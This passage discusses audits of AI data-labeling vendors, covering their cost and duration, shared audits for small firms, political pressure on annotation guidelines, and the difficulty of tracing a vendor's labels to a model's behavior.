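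Small vendors may be unable to afford an audit. If relabeling one expert task costs $150, 300 checks cost $45,000 and 12,000 cost $1.8 million. The $150 figure is near the bottom of the range that Chinese sellers quote for one record of a user's actions. Audits can also take too long. Fairwork needed 13 months to assess working conditions at one Appen site, and a developer could train and release a model in less time.

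One shared audit could replace separate inspections by each client, and fees could rise with a vendor's revenue. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small firm provide written procedures and declarations of conflicts instead of having a compliance department. The auditor could also use the largest samples for sensitive orders. But a small vendor that writes cybersecurity tasks may need a more thorough audit than a large one that labels images of shoes.

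An audit could also invite political pressure, because once an auditor has documented how annotators are told to treat vaccines or elections, officials would know which sentence to attack. The auditor could reduce this risk by reporting what a guideline says and how it changes labels, without ruling on whether it is correct. The guideline's version history could also record who requested each change and why, which would help document pressure from a government client, although an official could avoid the record by making the request by telephone. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing auditors may need protection from political shifts, but they concede that no design can guarantee value-free judgments.

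The hardest limitation to overcome is that only the developer can connect a dataset to a model's behavior. Liu and colleagues point out that developers mix each annotator's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, which makes it nearly impossible to judge one annotator by the finished model. Judging a whole vendor this way is less difficult but has the same problem. A developer may also discard half a delivery or give it little weight without the vendor knowing.

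The developer could confirm which deliveries it used by matching their digital fingerprints to the vendor's files. It could then train a smaller model with and without the vendor's labels and compare the two versions on tests that the auditor chose in advance. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance. This is expensive, and the labels may affect a small model differently from a large one. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still establish what the vendor asked of its annotators and what they delivered, but can only guess at the effect on the chatbot.
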